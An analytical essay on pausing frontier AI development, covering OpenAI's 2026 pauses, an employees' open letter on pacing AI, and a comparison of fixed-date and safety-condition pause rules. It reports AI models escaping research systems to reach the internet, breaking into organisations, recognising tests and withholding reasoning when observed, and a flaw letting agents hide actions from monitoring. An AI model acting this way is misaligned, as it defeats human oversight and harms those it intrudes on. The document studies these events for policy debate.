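OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* that the company had given no timetable for resuming its suspended work on Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

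A wider pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's research systems. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed on 1 October.

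Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity tests, apparently because its own models had broken into three organisations. It described these measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had delayed superintelligence by that long, they would have needed to reduce the probability of catastrophe by only about 0.05 percentage points to meet the break-even rule. The real delay was probably shorter, since rivals could continue working.

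To resume, however, OpenAI mostly had to show that it could contain and monitor its models during training, which is easier than showing that a model is safe to release. Rodriguez says that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it.

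OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met the conditions. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several further weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

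This suggests that a company's pause is more likely to be too short than too long. That is consistent with Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban, because he expects a company's pause to end quickly. Rodriguez explains that each week of a pause gives rivals time to release a better model and attract customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A rival's release could therefore end a pause before OpenAI had met its own conditions.

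In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledges that one company's restraint isn't enough. He says the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

### Asking for the means to pause

Employees of the AI companies had already raised the problem of coordination in an open letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it. A later copy of the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

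The signatories expect that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They say that industry and governments may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to set the pace of AI development.

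The letter's signatories want somebody to have the control over timing that the models assume. They don't propose a pause, a length for one or a condition for ending it. The Straits Times describes the letter as a call for a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the signatories ask for.

By early December 2026, nobody had that control. According to TVW, the Trump administration prefers a voluntary arrangement in which American intelligence agencies can examine advanced models before release. OpenAI suggested one possible tool in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published figures on how quickly its models had improved at predicting text during initial training, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the results to measure the pace of progress.

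Dario Amodei has also written a follow-up to his September essay, in which he lists five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even the best practices at Anthropic are "still woefully inadequate". Meanwhile, competition has continued, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had new models out in November.

### A fixed end date or a safety condition

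If governments agreed on a pause, they would have to choose whether to end it on a fixed date or once the system met a safety condition.

The table compares a three-year limit with a rule that allows a launch once the probability of catastrophe falls to 4 per cent. The starting risk is 20 per cent, and nobody knows in advance how well research will go.

| What researchers achieve | Three-year limit | Safety condition of 4% |
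|---|---|---|
| They halve the remaining risk each year | Launch at 2.5% risk | Launch after 2.3 years |
| They remove 5% of it each year | Launch at 17% risk | Launch after 31 years |
| They make no progress | Launch at 20% risk | No launch |

A pause that ends on a fixed date and one that ends when a safety condition is met give similar results if research goes well. If it goes badly, the fixed date allows a launch nearly as dangerous as one before the pause, while the safety condition delays launch for decades or forever. The choice depends on which of these failures is worse.

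People who mainly fear the harm from delay have reason to prefer a fixed date, because it limits how many people can die waiting and makes it harder for hesitant officials to keep postponing the launch. Those who think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone have reason to prefer a safety condition. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, any date in the next few years would probably arrive before the system was safe.

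Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban is a reason to set a pause's end date in advance, but his model of safety testing supports a rule that responds to evidence. He proposes a finite suspension by the United States and China, which suggests that he trusts a fixed date more when governments are in charge.

OpenAI's pauses show that a safety condition doesn't have to lead to a long wait. The company set its own conditions, judged whether it had met them and had a strong commercial reason to resume. An independent international body would have no such reason to hurry, and its members might fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a delay. Even if both applied the same condition, the company could end a pause too soon and the international body could end it too late.

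A renewable pause would be a compromise. It might last a year at first, and members could extend it for another year only if they expected that year's research to reduce the risk by more than the break-even rule requires. In the example, the pause would last four years if researchers halved the risk each year and eight years if they cut it by 5 per cent each year. If the first year brought no progress and nobody expected any from the second, the pause would end after one year.

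Members would still have to judge how much safer another year would make the system, and safety tests may be too crude to measure this. They might also find a reason to renew the pause every year. Requiring a large majority for each extension would make repeated renewals harder, but it would also let a few impatient members end the pause while research was still going well.
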